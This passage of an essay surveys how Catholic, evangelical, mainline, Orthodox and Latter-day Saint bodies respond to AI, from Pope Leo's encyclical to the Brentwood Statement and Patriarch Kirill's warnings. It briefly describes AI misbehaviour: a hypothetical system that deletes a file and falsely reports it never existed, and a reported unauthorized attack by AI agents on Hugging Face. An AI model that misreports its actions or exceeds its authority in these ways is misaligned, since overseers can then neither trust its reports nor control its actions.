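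The commission is less reliable on the technology. It expects AGI to depend on future quantum processors, but the companies now pursuing AGI train their systems on conventional chips. A reader who trusted the commission would conclude that AGI requires a separate hardware breakthrough first. William Jones of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risk, quoted the definition in Compact's *How the Pope Can Fight AI Disaster* without the quantum processors. He also called it the first substantial mention of AGI in official Church teaching, overlooking *Antiqua et Nova*.

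Leo cited the commission's study in his encyclical but left out the subject of AGI, even though the Catholic magazine Commonweal considered the commission's publications a fairly reliable sign of what a pope is about to teach. The pope is free to reject the commission's advice.

The firmest warning came from Benanti, a Franciscan who advises the Vatican, in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, published just before Christmas 2025. He wrote that nobody should develop superintelligence without enough oversight, a broad and verified scientific consensus that it can be built safely and controllably, and clear public consent. He called building uncontrollable systems morally unacceptable and asked for binding treaties with independent enforcement.

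Benanti's conditions cover both problems that arose over paragraph 107 of the encyclical, since public consent bears on who chooses an AI system's values and scientific consensus bears on whether the system will pursue them. The conditions also put the burden of proof on the builders, so a government would not have to show that a disaster was likely before stopping a project. Benanti doesn't explain who would certify the consensus, or what should happen if the public consents in one country and refuses in another.

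He was also speaking only for himself. In *Vatican Request for Information on the State of AI*, Wiaterek called the article an insider's view and noted that people working on AI safety were still waiting for an official document. Of these four texts, the more authoritative ones give weaker warnings. A friar asks for a conditional ban, an advisory commission mentions loss of control, a doctrinal note discusses existential risk only in connection with weapons, and the pope's encyclical contains no such warning.

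### What the critics miss

Transformer's reviewer thought this silence was the encyclical's most damning fault, and wanted Leo to discuss AGI, the catastrophes that leading scientists associate with it, and the companies' own belief that they are creating something closer to a new species than a tool. Leo's language looked soft beside that of *Antiqua et Nova* and Benanti's article. A reader commenting on the review asked whether the head of an AI company would rather receive a lecture on water use and data or a demand for independent evaluation before any release. That undersells Leo, who does ask for independent oversight and rigorous evaluation, though he doesn't make a system's release depend on the result.

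Zvi Mowshowitz is less concerned about the missing words than about paragraph 99, where Leo denies that AI understands what it produces. He reads Leo as permanently excluding AI from the things people have to think of as minds. On this view, AI remains a tool whatever it can do, and the question of existential risk never comes up. Mowshowitz concludes that Leo addresses only fairly ordinary dangers, though he admits that those alone are a lot to deal with.

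Haggstrom also traces the omission to paragraph 99. He worries about its effect on readers, because a pope who covers so many risks of AI but leaves out extinction implies that it is too remote to take seriously. He compares Leo with secular academics such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, who also deny that AI is intelligent and dismiss existential risk. He would have overlooked his disagreements with Leo about work for the sake of an alliance against reckless companies, but he considers the omission of extinction a worse flaw.

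Leo's omission of biological weapons is harder to excuse than his omission of superintelligence. A chatbot could help a small group design a virus without understanding anything or escaping human control, and the danger doesn't depend on a forecast that machines will outthink humanity. The subject fits easily into Catholic social teaching, which is mostly about what people do to one another, because a person intends the harm. The Vatican had already warned about malicious users in *Antiqua et Nova*, and Leo could have added the example in a sentence.

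Matthew Walther, a Catholic writer, objected from the opposite side. He argued that the lesson of Babel is not to build at all, and that Leo was wrong to offer a better way of building. Genesis gives this reading some support, since God stops the work on the tower and doesn't show the builders a better way. But applied to all AI, the lesson would also forbid a program that finds tumors on a scan. Leo's contrast between Babel and Jerusalem would let Catholics treat a medical program like Jerusalem's wall, which was worth rebuilding, and superintelligence like Babel's tower, which nobody should have started, though Leo never says whether he sees superintelligence that way.

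### Does it matter whether AI understands?

Christopher Olah, the Anthropic co-founder who spoke at the launch, endorsed the encyclical but signaled that he disagreed with paragraph 99, according to both Mowshowitz and Haggstrom. Their explanation of the omission depends on an inference from "AI does not understand" to "AI cannot become dangerous". Leo never explicitly makes that inference, and the conclusion doesn't follow, because a system is dangerous if it is very good at getting results and the results are bad. A chess program beats every grandmaster without understanding, in Leo's sense, what a game is, and a virus can kill millions without understanding anything.

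To infer from paragraph 99 that AI is safe, one must also assume that a machine needs true understanding to do something a catastrophe requires, such as making long plans or deceiving people. Leo gives a reason to doubt this when he warns that AI can create the illusion of a relationship. If an AI that only simulates friendship can change how a lonely man spends his evenings, it can also change what an engineer agrees to do. A reader who commented on Benanti's article pointed out that even if people have souls and machines do not, nobody knows exactly what souls do. The lack of a soul therefore sets no known limit on what AI can achieve.

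Paragraph 99 can even support the case for caution. A superintelligent system without a conscience would present the same problem as an autonomous weapon, on a much larger scale. Benanti, for example, believes that an algorithm can never have "the breath of life" and doubts that computation can produce subjective experience, but he still fears that AI could become humanity's master.

The older texts also count against Haggstrom's explanation that denying AI can think led to silence about catastrophe. In paragraph 12 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican states that AI can perform sophisticated tasks but cannot think, yet later in the document it treats existential risk as serious. The International Theological Commission contrasts AGI with the intelligence of people who have bodies and histories, but it also warns about losing control. A more likely cause of the silence is the focus of Catholic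 social teaching on how people treat one another. Haggstrom could reply that the denial still made the subject easier to leave out, and nothing in these texts rules that out.

The denial carries a practical danger for people who oversee AI. Suppose a system deletes a customer's file and then reports that the file never existed. An engineer who thinks AI merely imitates speech might call this a glitch, reasoning that only someone who understands can lie. A colleague who asks what the system gained by the false report, and checks whether it does the same thing elsewhere, is more likely to catch a serious fault. He doesn't need to believe that the machine is conscious, just as chess players don't when they predict a program's moves by asking what it is trying to do. A Catholic engineer can accept everything in paragraph 99 and still investigate faults the way the colleague does.

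### The case for saying less

Popes write teachings meant to last for centuries, so they have reason to avoid forecasts that could prove wrong within a year. Wiaterek points out that the Vatican deliberates for a long time because a later pope cannot revoke a teaching as easily as a new government can drop its predecessor's policy. John Paul II wrote 14 encyclicals in 27 years. John XXIII published *Pacem in Terris*, which dealt with nuclear weapons, in 1963, about two decades after the Manhattan Project. Even Jones, a contributor to Compact who wanted Leo to speak out, accepted that superintelligence is a contested idea and that the Vatican would not want later events to prove it wrong.

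The Vatican also cannot test for itself what AI can do. Much of the best information belongs to companies that have financial reasons to control it, and by the time they release a model they usually have a better one. Wiaterek suggested an open request for evidence, which would let the pope hear from former employees of AI companies and from people who could never get a meeting in Rome. Because the request would be public, a company that ignored the pope or misled him would risk embarrassment.

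These are good reasons for Leo not to name a date, but weaker reasons for silence. He could have written that a company must not build a system unless it can show that it can control it. That rule would hold whether superintelligence arrives next year or never, while his remarks on data labeling and water use will probably become outdated sooner. The Vatican had also been in contact with worried scientists. According to Noema's *Only God Can Save Us*, a group that included Benanti and the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton met there in September 2025.

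Other defenders reply that the critics misunderstood the encyclical's subject. In the *Catholic Herald* article *Reactions to Magnifica Humanitas reveal anxieties of the AI age*, Cusack (2026) wrote that Leo was writing social doctrine, not science fiction. He thinks Leo is asking who governs the systems that increasingly manage work, communication and war, and whether ordinary people can still understand and challenge them. Benanti defended the encyclical in *Nature* on similar grounds, though this defense differs somewhat from his own warning five months earlier.

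Part of this defense is convincing. A company in a race has a reason to cut short its safety tests whether it is building a customer-service chatbot or a superintelligence. The international agreement Leo wants on the arms race could therefore lower the risk of catastrophe, though he doesn't give that as his reason.

But asking who should govern AI assumes that it can be governed. Some of Leo's remedies could also do harm once AI becomes dangerous enough. He wants algorithms and data to serve everyone instead of enriching a few companies. Sharing a good translation program widely would do that, but sharing a program that can design a deadly virus would give it to every group that wants one. Restricting that program would concentrate power in whoever kept it. Leo's principles support both sharing power and protecting life, and he doesn't explain how to choose when they conflict.

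The remaining worry is that warnings about superintelligence could damage the Church's credibility. Another reader of Transformer's review commented that nobody has settled whether AI progress will level off, and that warnings many people find exaggerated could backfire. *The Vatican Just Outmaneuvered Washington on AI*, from the Washington security think tank CSIS, is harsher and dismisses the fear of a rogue AGI as science fiction that distracts policymakers from harms already accumulating. If a pope predicted a disaster that never came, people might also be less willing to listen to him about jobs and weapons.

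The Vatican had already avoided this problem in *Antiqua et Nova*, which reported some researchers' fears and asked people to take them seriously without adopting any prediction as its own. Jones wanted the Church to go further and help create a taboo, as it had with human cloning. Around 2000, he writes, Vatican documents, campaigns, national laws and non-binding international statements together discouraged cloning, and the taboo has largely held for two decades.

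The comparison has limits. Superintelligence promises enormous profits, while cloning a person promised little, and it is harder to define than a clone because experts disagree about where it begins. Still, the precedent partly answers the worry about credibility. The Church condemned human cloning when it was only a prospect, and people generally see its absence since then as a success rather than a false alarm.

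### After the calls for a slowdown

Concerns about superintelligence and catastrophic risk became harder to dismiss as science fiction in September 2026, when the people building the technology asked for a slowdown. Christian (2026) reported in *Experts*, for the Catholic news agency OSV News, that they included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to deliberately pace automated AI development.

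Two Catholic specialists endorsed the warnings. Matthew Harvey Sanders called them "reasonable" and "overdue". He runs Longbeard, the company behind Magisterium AI, which answers questions using authoritative Church sources. Brian Patrick Green, who directs technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center and belongs to the Vatican's working group on AI ethics, argued that the people closest to the technology know best what it can do and deserve great respect on this subject. Neither man was speaking for the Holy See.

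Green is right that insiders have seen systems that the public has not. Their warning also seems to go against their own interests, since a slowdown could cost their companies money. But a rule that slowed everyone might protect the leading companies from newer rivals, and anyone who shares Leo's suspicion of concentrated power would ask who sets the pace. That is a reason to want outside inspectors, but the warning should still be taken seriously.

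Enforcing Benanti's conditions for superintelligence would require the kind of international institution that Leo called for in October, because somebody has to decide whether scientists agree that a system is controllable and stop any company that goes ahead without that agreement.

Any such body would need the cooperation of the United States, where the leading companies are based. On September 22, President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he planned to encourage AI and "not rein it in". He also wanted to rename AI "superintelligence", so a pope who now wrote about superintelligence would have to explain that he did not mean AI in general.

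## What do evangelicals and other Protestants say about AI?

A group of mostly evangelical leaders wrote to President Trump about AI sixteen months before he told the United Nations that he would not rein it in. They wanted the United States to win the AI race, but without building smarter-than-human machines that nobody could control. Southern Baptists had already published two statements on AI, but had not mentioned that danger in either.

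### What the documents ask for

In 2018, Google employees objected to Project Maven, in which the company's AI searched drone video for possible military targets, and Google backed out of the contract. The ERLC, the Southern Baptists' policy arm, thought the ethical principles Google published afterwards lacked moral clarity. It argued that Christians should not take their framework from companies or governments, and it gathered specialists in medicine, law, foreign policy, theology, business and technology to draft a Christian framework.

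The ERLC's *Evangelical Statement of Principles* was finished in April 2019. The signers included the president of the Southern Baptist Convention, the head of the conservative organization Focus on the Family, the president of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition and a senior manager at Amazon. Christianity Today, an evangelical magazine whose editor in chief also signed, reported that experts on faith and AI applauded the statement. Mind Matters' *New Evangelical Statement on AI is Balanced and Well-Informed* (2019) welcomed it as a change from religious statements on technology that often sound "curmudgeonly and reactionary".

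Each of its twelve articles pairs something the signers affirm with something they deny. On work, they affirm that the church must help care for people who lose their jobs, and deny that society should use AI to move toward lives of pure leisure, even if it could afford to. On data, they deny that consent alone makes it right to collect and exploit personal information. They welcome better medical diagnosis but reject AI as a way of "improving, changing, or completing human beings", a view close to Leo's later objection to transhumanism.

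The article on war requires "human oversight or review" of any lethal action that AI conducts or substantially enables. If a drone chose and killed a target, an officer studying the recording the next morning would arguably count as review. Leo rules out leaving the decision to the machine, so the article leaves room for weapons that he would ban. But the signers did insist that people bear full moral responsibility for whatever such a system does.

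The signers say that neither developers nor governments should set the rules for AI without the public, but they propose no agency, test or limit.

The resolution that Southern Baptist delegates passed in June 2023 is shorter and more general. Kristen Ferguson, vice chair of the committee that presented it, told Baptist Press (2023) that the growing use of these technologies had prompted the committee to act. The delegates complain that companies often develop technology merely for profit and efficiency, to the detriment of human dignity. They ask civic, industry and government leaders to "develop, maintain, regulate, and use" AI with the utmost care. They endorse regulation in principle but do not propose specific rules.

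Alford (2023), in *SBC becomes first major denomination to pass resolution on artificial intelligence*, expected the Southern Baptist Convention's resolution to guide the denomination's lobbyists as well as its church leaders, but it gives lobbyists little they can use. In its policy brief *Support Efforts to Shape Artificial Intelligence and Technology that Emphasize Human Dignity*, the denomination's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission (ERLC) quotes the resolution at length and insists that dignity belongs at the center of any AI regulation, but doesn't name a bill.

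The May 2025 letter to Trump came from a different part of the evangelical world. Its lead signers were two ministers with ties to the president, according to TIME's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. Johnnie Moore, who founded a public relations firm, had served on Trump's evangelical board during his first campaign, and Samuel Rodriguez had spoken at his 2017 inauguration. Fox News counted 18 signers at the time. The Future of Life Institute's website, which carries the text as *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), now lists more than thirty, including a Latter-day Saint and a retired Church of England vicar.

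The signers assure Trump that they don't want AI to slow down, and they write of the race with other countries, "There is no alternative. We must win." They say America should rapidly develop AI for medicine and other practical uses, but should not build "autonomous smarter-than-human machines" that no one can control. They ask him to set up an advisory council, or give the job to an existing body, and to include people of faith and ethicists whose main motive isn't commercial.

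These two demands are compatible only if a country can win the race without building such a machine. The signers don't say what Trump should do if a rival were about to build one first. An advisory council also could not stop an American company from trying. But these evangelicals addressed the loss of control directly a year before Leo published an encyclical that leaves it out.

In April 2026, pastors, professors and representatives of every national Southern Baptist body met at the headquarters of Lifeway, the denomination's publisher, to draft what became Lifeway's *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026). The principal drafter was Jason Thacker, who had also led the 2019 project. The statement, written for ministers, says pastors should tell their congregations about any use of AI, never let it replace counseling or mentoring, and be very cautious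 about entering members' private information into it.

| | Image of God | Jobs | Weapons | AI that nobody can control | Request to government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **2019 statement** | Central | Care for people who lose work | Human oversight or review | Absent | Let the public help shape policy |
| **2023 resolution** | Central | Absent | Absent | Absent | Regulate "with the utmost care" |
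| **2025 letter to Trump** | Absent | Warning of mass unemployment | Absent, beyond a plea to stop "nefarious actors" | Do not build it | Create an advisory council |
| **2026 Brentwood Statement** | Central | Only the work of ministry | Absent | Absent | None |

Only one of the documents deals with loss of control, and it is also the only one that never mentions the image of God. The two ideas could easily go together, since someone who believes that people have infinite worth has a strong reason not to risk all of their lives. But the Southern Baptist drafters instead used the image of God to explain what a human being is.

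### Only people bear the image of God

When the ERLC released the 2019 statement, it argued that if a person is only a highly advanced organic computer, then people are worth what they contribute, and some are worth more than others. On that view, which the ERLC rejects, it should count against a woman with advanced dementia that she can no longer reason as well as a chatbot. Christians who share the ERLC's view would say her ability to reason doesn't affect her worth, because God gave her that worth and she never had to earn it.

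Pope Leo makes the same argument, which becomes more useful as machines gain skills. If only people can be moral agents, a company also can't blame its product for what the product did.

The 2019 signers therefore reject AI personhood, meaning the legal or moral status of a person. They deny that anyone should assign technology "a level of human identity, worth, dignity, or moral agency", however advanced it becomes. The Indian evangelical theologian Vinay Samuel similarly holds that AI cannot become conscious in the way humans are, and warns that it has revived an old urge "to play God", according to Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues* (2026).

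But this frame is a weak guide to danger. The 2019 signers expect AI to "far surpass many human abilities", and they write that they don't fear the future because nothing people create can defeat God's plan or take humanity's place as the bearers of his image. That is a claim about humanity's status, which even a pandemic that killed a billion people would not change, and Christians still support vaccines. A reader could accept the whole 2019 statement and still not know whether a powerful AI system could kill people.

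### AI as a tool to use well

In Genesis, God tells the first people to cultivate the earth and rule over it. Evangelicals read this as a mandate to make things, so they regard AI as a product of abilities that God intended people to use. They also believe that people are stewards of creation and will answer to God for what they do with it.

This approach helps people with decisions they actually face. *The Work of Our Hands*, the ERLC's 2025 guide for churches, discusses a series of cases. It allows a church with many new immigrants to use an AI translator, as long as a native speaker reviews the written translations and the church tries to develop a leader who speaks the language. When a woman who faces a long wait for a counselor asks her pastor about a therapy chatbot, the guide strongly discourages it and recommends that the pastor and other members support her instead. It also recommends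 turning off software that fills in missing details about visitors from outside sources, because the visitors never agreed to it.

Evangelicals disagree about whether AI itself is neutral. The signers of the 2019 evangelical statement denied only that the *use* of AI is morally neutral. By 2025 the ERLC was teaching that AI "is not a neutral tool", because it pushes people toward efficiency and convenience and changes how they see God and one another. Pope Leo argues similarly in his encyclical that designers build moral choices into a system. But Gloo, a technology company that serves churches, says technology is "inherently neutral".

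The disagreement over whether AI is neutral affects what a church would do. If it is neutral, a pastor only has to check that people use it for good purposes. If it isn't, a member who uses a chatbot only for Bible study may still lose the patience that studying used to teach him, and the pastor has to ask about that too.

Neither side says much about AI systems that stop behaving like tools. A steward can answer for an AI translator's mistakes because he can check its work and switch it off. The letter to Trump is about machines that a steward could neither check nor switch off.

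### Gloo and the case for Christian AI

Gloo's executives argue that Christians should help build AI so that it serves the church's mission. In *Shaping Tech for Good*, Skytland, a Gloo vice president, writes that Christ walked on roads that Rome built for its armies, and that the apostles sailed on ships designed for war. He also thinks Christians were wrong to stay out of social media while others designed it. People already ask chatbots about God, so someone will decide how the chatbots answer, and he wants believers to be involved.

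The Brentwood Statement, written by Southern Baptists, accepts part of this. It says that God can and does use AI to carry the gospel, but that no one should present AI as a substitute for a missionary. It holds that the Holy Spirit changes lives and that people have to share the gospel.

Gloo has also tried to measure whether AI models behave as it wants. Its Flourishing AI benchmark scores the leading chatbots in seven categories and draws on Harvard research about well-being, according to Axios' *Boulder-based Gloo evaluates AI on faith values* (2026). A Christian version asks each model 807 questions and examines how it handles subjects such as forgiveness, generosity and moral responsibility. Pat Gelsinger, Gloo's executive chairman, said in Gloo's announcement that the leading models "default to generic language that can dilute or distort Christian principles".

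*Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, by the company Gloo, argues that alignment is fundamentally a problem of formation, "not merely a safety problem". Safety work tries to stop AI from doing damage, while formation is about what kind of people AI helps its users become. The argument has some merit, since a chatbot could pass every safety test and still leave a teenager a little lonelier and more self-absorbed each month.

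But Gloo uses the word alignment in an unusual sense. Most researchers use it to describe a system's goals, which a test of 807 answers can't establish. A model that writes well about forgiveness has shown that it can produce text that Christian evaluators like. That doesn't show how it would behave if it had access to a company's bank account and a reason to hide a mistake. In *Flourishing in the Age of AI*, an essay for Gloo, the theologian Ed Stetzer also judges technology by flourishing, and says that "Not even safety" will do as a substitute. He calls the question of how to prevent harm reasonable but not deep enough. It may not be the deepest question, but it has to come first if the harm is a catastrophe, because people must be alive to flourish.

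Another difficulty is whose Christianity a Christian AI should reflect. A writer for Christianity Today noticed that Gloo's website invited users to set filters so that the results matched their own values, and asked what "values-aligned" meant. Steele Billings, who runs Gloo's AI business, explained that the company starts with Microsoft's rules for responsible AI and adds its own standards and Christian training data. That doesn't resolve the difficulty. Christian formation sometimes requires telling people what they would rather not hear, and filters that users set themselves will tend to screen that out.

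### The race with China

The 2025 letter assumes that America should win the AI race and offers little argument for it. Thacker gave a better one in Christianity Today in 2019, writing that China and other governments use AI to control their people, demean minorities and threaten religious freedom. If the country that leads in AI can sell its systems abroad and set the standards for them, then Christians have a religious reason to want that country to be one whose constitution protects worship.

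This is a good argument against exporting surveillance technology but a weaker one for racing China to build more advanced AI. China doesn't need the world's best AI to recognize faces outside a mosque, so an American lead would not take that ability away. The 2019 statement condemns the use of AI to suppress free expression and does not single out any country, so an American agency that tracked churchgoers would violate the same principle.

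Racing also works against the letter's other request, because a government that must always win has a reason to skip the tests that would reveal whether anyone can control a new system. The signers seem to see this problem, since they say victory must not come "at any cost", but they don't say which sacrifices would be too great. If the danger is a machine that nobody controls, the country that builds it first is likely to be harmed first.

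### Families and children

Parents can want to protect their children from AI without a theory of what machines are or a view on who will lead the world in AI. They can see a son confiding in a chatbot or a daughter who no longer writes her own essays. The signers of the 2019 evangelical statement on AI condemned its use for sexual purposes. The ERLC's guide describes a youth pastor who learns that some students have never written a paper without AI. The guide advises the pastor to start by asking them why, because many of them feel exhausted and see no other way to cope.

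This concern has brought evangelicals into politics more readily than the others. In 2025, Congress considered a provision in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act that would have stopped states from regulating AI. *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence* explains that the National Association of Evangelicals, an umbrella body for evangelical denominations, had joined other faith leaders in opposing the ban. The association said that AI was starting to shape schools, workplaces, hospitals and homes, and that both federal and state governments had to protect citizens from abuse. In a November letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), faith leaders told the leaders of both parties in Congress that they opposed another attempt to override state AI laws.

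The weakness of this approach is its limited scope. A law that keeps companion chatbots away from 14-year-olds would be worth having, but it would do nothing about a dangerous system that a company was testing internally and had not yet sold.

### Why all of these views survive together

Evangelicals have no shared text on AI like the encyclical that Catholics can argue over. When Gloo says that technology is neutral and the ERLC says that it isn't, nobody has the authority to decide between them, and a Baptist pastor can follow either without breaking a rule. Both outlooks can appear at the same event. ChurchLeaders' *AI Conference Explores How Christians Can Shape the Future of Tech* describes one that Richard Land, the former head of the ERLC, opened by urging Christians to engage with AI so that it would not become dehumanizing. Gelsinger followed with a keynote that told them to embrace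 it.

This freedom let Moore and Rodriguez warn the president about uncontrollable machines without waiting for a committee of theologians. A denomination would probably have taken years to agree on such a warning, if it agreed at all. The drawback is that influence goes to whoever has money, a platform or connections in the White House.

How these groups frame AI seems to depend a good deal on their audience. Southern Baptists writing for pastors emphasize the image of God and the wise use of tools. Gloo, which sells AI products, emphasizes building. The ministers who wrote to Trump emphasized winning the AI race, called him "the AI President" and told him that he led the world "by Divine Providence". People appealing to a politician tend to describe a problem in terms he already likes, so the letter is poor evidence of how its signers privately weigh the race against the danger.

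Party loyalty has limits, however. In the fight over state laws, evangelicals were prepared to oppose part of a Republican president's main bill. It may have helped that they were defending children and the states' right to govern themselves, both conservative causes. Asking Trump to halt the development of more powerful AI would have meant opposing both the companies and the race, and the signers of the 2025 letter made a point of saying they were not doing that.

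Trust in business varies too. The letter's signers call themselves "pro-economic prosperity" and respectfully quote technology executives' warnings. The ERLC began its work out of distrust of Google, and the 2023 delegates criticized companies that put profit ahead of dignity. But this distrust hasn't led them to demand any particular limit on what a company may build. The ERLC mostly tries to give Christians, including those who work in the industry, a better ethic than their employers offer.

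### Mainline Protestants, Anglicans and the World Council of Churches

Mainline Protestants, who belong to older and generally more liberal denominations, share many of the evangelicals' worries about AI in church. The largest differences between evangelical and mainline pastors in Christianity Today's *Young, Educated, and Urban Pastors Are Most Likely to Use AI* (2026) are only seven to nine points. Evangelical pastors worry more that AI isn't a person and so shouldn't deliver God's word, while mainline pastors worry more about plagiarism.

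Evangelicals and other Protestants differ more clearly in the topics they choose. *Can AI be redeemed?*, in the Uniting Church in Australia magazine Insights, discussed the 2019 evangelical statement and singled out its article on data mining as politically contentious. In *AI Is Made In Our Image. Here's Why That's a Problem*, Lee (2023) interviewed the scholar Noreen Herzfeld for Sojourners, a Christian social-justice magazine. The title presents AI's resemblance to humans as a problem, whereas evangelicals reassure people that AI doesn't bear God's image.

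The World Council of Churches, a fellowship of Protestant, Anglican and Orthodox churches, has focused on governments. Its central committee issued a statement on the unregulated development of AI in June 2023, and the council has backed a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Its position on weapons is much closer to Leo's position on war than to the "oversight or review" that evangelicals called for in 2019.

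The Church of England has a more direct route to lawmakers, because some of its bishops sit in the House of Lords. Steven Croft, then bishop of Oxford, served on the Lords committee that proposed in 2018 that AI should never have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. In 2024 the archbishop of Canterbury, Justin Welby, signed the Rome Call, the Vatican's pledge on AI ethics.

Evangelicals care about justice. The signers of the 2019 evangelical statement on AI wrote that nobody should misuse data to "strengthen the powerful, or demean the weak", and they devoted an article to bias. But they mostly appeal to the conscience of the person who uses or designs AI, whereas the World Council and the Lords committee asked for rules.

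### What changed in 2026

Southern Baptist delegates met in Orlando on June 9 and 10, about two weeks after Leo published *Magnifica Humanitas*. They adopted eleven resolutions, according to Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026), and none of the eleven in the Southern Baptist Convention's *Proposed Resolutions* (2026) is about AI. In the closest one, on churches that meet online, the delegates state that taking part through a screen does not fulfill the Bible's pattern of worship. The Brentwood Statement came out the same month, but its drafters had met before the encyclical appeared, so it can't have begun as a reply.

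In Gloo's reply, Skytland praised Leo for insisting on the word "human" and agreed with him that the people who build AI shape it. He quoted Leo's sentence that technology "is never neutral", but a few paragraphs later he repeated Gloo's belief that technology is neutral. He can hold both views if he means that AI has no character until people give it one, but Leo denies that AI is ever without one.

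Skytland also listed questions that Gloo is discussing with the leading AI companies, including what type of being AI is, since he finds the word "machine" insufficient, and what community an AI could belong to. The Southern Baptist leaders had written in the Brentwood Statement that Christians "must not blur the line between humanity and machine in any way". These Protestants attend the same conferences, but they are moving in opposite directions on a question that evangelicals had treated as settled since 2019.

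By the autumn some evangelicals had begun to discuss the risk of human extinction from AI. On September 15 the British evangelical newspaper Evangelicals Now reported in *AI takeover* that warnings about superintelligence had "exploded into the public consciousness" and that Christians were starting to weigh in. An Anthropic researcher had put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than ten percent, and in July a swarm of AI agents had carried out an unauthorized attack on Hugging Face, an AI development platform.

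Other evangelicals kept to older themes that autumn. Two South Korean scholars told a meeting of evangelical theologians in October that churches should respond to AI and brain technology with embodied community and a renewed account of human worth, according to Christian Daily International's *South Korean theologians say AI and brain technology push churches* (2026). Billings told the same outlet in *Abundance or dystopia?* (2026) that most people "don't see a tidal wave coming", and concluded that Christians have a calling to shape the technology.

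Southern Baptist delegates vote on resolutions at their annual meeting in June, so they have not yet had a chance to respond to the September warnings.

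## What do other churches and religions say about AI?

Patriarch Kirill, who heads the Russian Orthodox Church, echoed the scientists' warnings about AI on November 26, 2026. Ананьева (2026), in *Патриарх Кирилл*, reported for Russian state television's website that he saw serious reasons to fear AI getting out of control. He repeated the view that AI might decide people were an unnecessary link in the chain of production, and said that the Apocalypse had never seemed so close. Pope Leo made no similar statements in his encyclical.

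According to Kommersant's *Патриарх Кирилл связал приближение апокалипсиса с развитием ИИ* (2026), Patriarch Kirill said that people can keep AI under control only through will and morality, and that only belief in God gives them the chance to preserve these. That is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to build a dangerous system, because a person with a conscience may refuse. It helps much less once the system exists, because good character doesn't help an engineer predict what it will do. Kirill also called AI more powerful than nuclear energy, which governments control with inspectors and treaties.

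Patriarch Kirill was speaking to the World Russian People's Council, an ultraconservative forum. In November 2024 he had dismissed alarm about nuclear war at the same forum, saying that Russia's enemies were exploiting it. Christians do not fear the end of the world, he said, because they are waiting for Christ to return, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Patriarch Kirill dismisses nuclear fears* (2024).

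Politics probably explains why an AI apocalypse should worry people more than a nuclear one, since theology alone doesn't. Russia has a huge nuclear arsenal, while the leading AI companies are American. The forum's language about the end times was already political. In March 2024 its members had declared the invasion of Ukraine a "holy war" against the rule of the Antichrist (Flogaus, 2025). The Orthodox businessman Konstantin Malofeev wants a sovereign Russian AI trained on "correct" sources, from the Gospel to Dostoevsky and the nationalist philosopher Alexander Dugin, according to the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media. His plan is to compete in AI, much as American evangelicals urged Trump to do.

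### Orthodox Christians

Kirill cannot speak for all Orthodox Christians, who belong to a family of self-governing churches, and his own church has no agreed teaching on AI. In December 2025, the priest Tarasiy Borozenets wrote in OrthoChristian's *Orthodox Attitude Toward AI* that the church had no single document on the subject, only general principles from 2000 that technology must serve people and respect their freedom. On October 22, 2026, the Holy Synod, the church's governing council of bishops, told its bioethics commission to work out a position and added "high technologies" to the commission's name, according to RIA Novosti's *В РПЦ выработают церковную позицию по ИИ* (2026). Kirill gave his speech five weeks later, before the commission had produced a position.

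Orthodox writers rely on the concept of the person, made in the image of God and for communion with others. Evangelicals start from the same verse of Genesis but mostly ask what rank a machine could have. Orthodox clergy worry more about what happens to relationships when a machine comes between people. Kirill has warned that a society whose members lose the ability to communicate also loses the ability to love and forgive. Borozenets therefore treats chatbots for "confession" as a red line, along with social scoring, manipulation through personalized content, and weapons that kill without human participation.

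The priest's list does not include losing control of AI, and he advised readers not to treat AI as a "sign of the end times". A reader asked in a comment on the article why the Church was tolerating a technology whose creators think it might cause extinction. Eleven months later, the patriarch's view seemed closer to the reader's than to the priest's.

Russian clergy also disagree about whether AI is neutral. Borozenets reports that Vladimir Legoyda, the church's spokesman, considers any tool value-neutral, which Leo denies. But many share Leo's view that AI has no consciousness or moral freedom. About fifty theologians and academics discussed his encyclical at a Moscow church institute in June 2026. Radonezh's *В ОЦАД обсудили антропологические и социальные вызовы искусственного интеллекта* (2026) records that the moderator highlighted this thesis.

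Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew of Constantinople ranks first in honor among Orthodox bishops but cannot command the other Orthodox churches. He has spoken about AI since at least December 2024. *Ecumenical Patriarch Bartholomew on AI* (2026), an admiring collection of his addresses from Orthodox Times, shows him welcoming AI's uses in medicine and education while warning about privacy and inequality. He says that science cannot answer humanity's great problems, above all death. In May 2025 he warned of an "impending robotocracy", according to Newsday (2025). No council of bishops has turned these speeches into a ruling.

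### Latter-day Saints

Unlike the Orthodox, the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has a rule that applies to every congregation. Its *General Handbook* sets policy for leaders and members worldwide, and the church's two highest governing bodies, the First Presidency and the Quorum of the Twelve Apostles, oversee its contents, according to Church News (2025). In the church-owned Deseret News (2026), Johnnie Moore, the evangelical who helped lead the letter to Trump, called this centralized leadership a shining example of efficiency.

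The church added a section on AI in December 2025. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives its four rules:

- Members should use AI in uplifting ways that fit the church's teachings.
- AI may help with research, editing and translation, but cannot replace the spiritual work of preparing talks, lessons, prayers or blessings.
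- Leaders should not rely on AI for advice to members on medical, financial, legal or other sensitive matters.
- Nobody should enter confidential church information into AI tools that the church does not provide or manage.

These rules rest on the belief that God still gives revelation, both to the church's leaders and to ordinary members who seek it. Receiving it takes effort, which is why the apostle David Bednar told students that there are "no spiritual shortcuts". A man who asks a chatbot to write a blessing for his sick daughter skips the prayer that was supposed to inspire it, though the wording may be better than his own.

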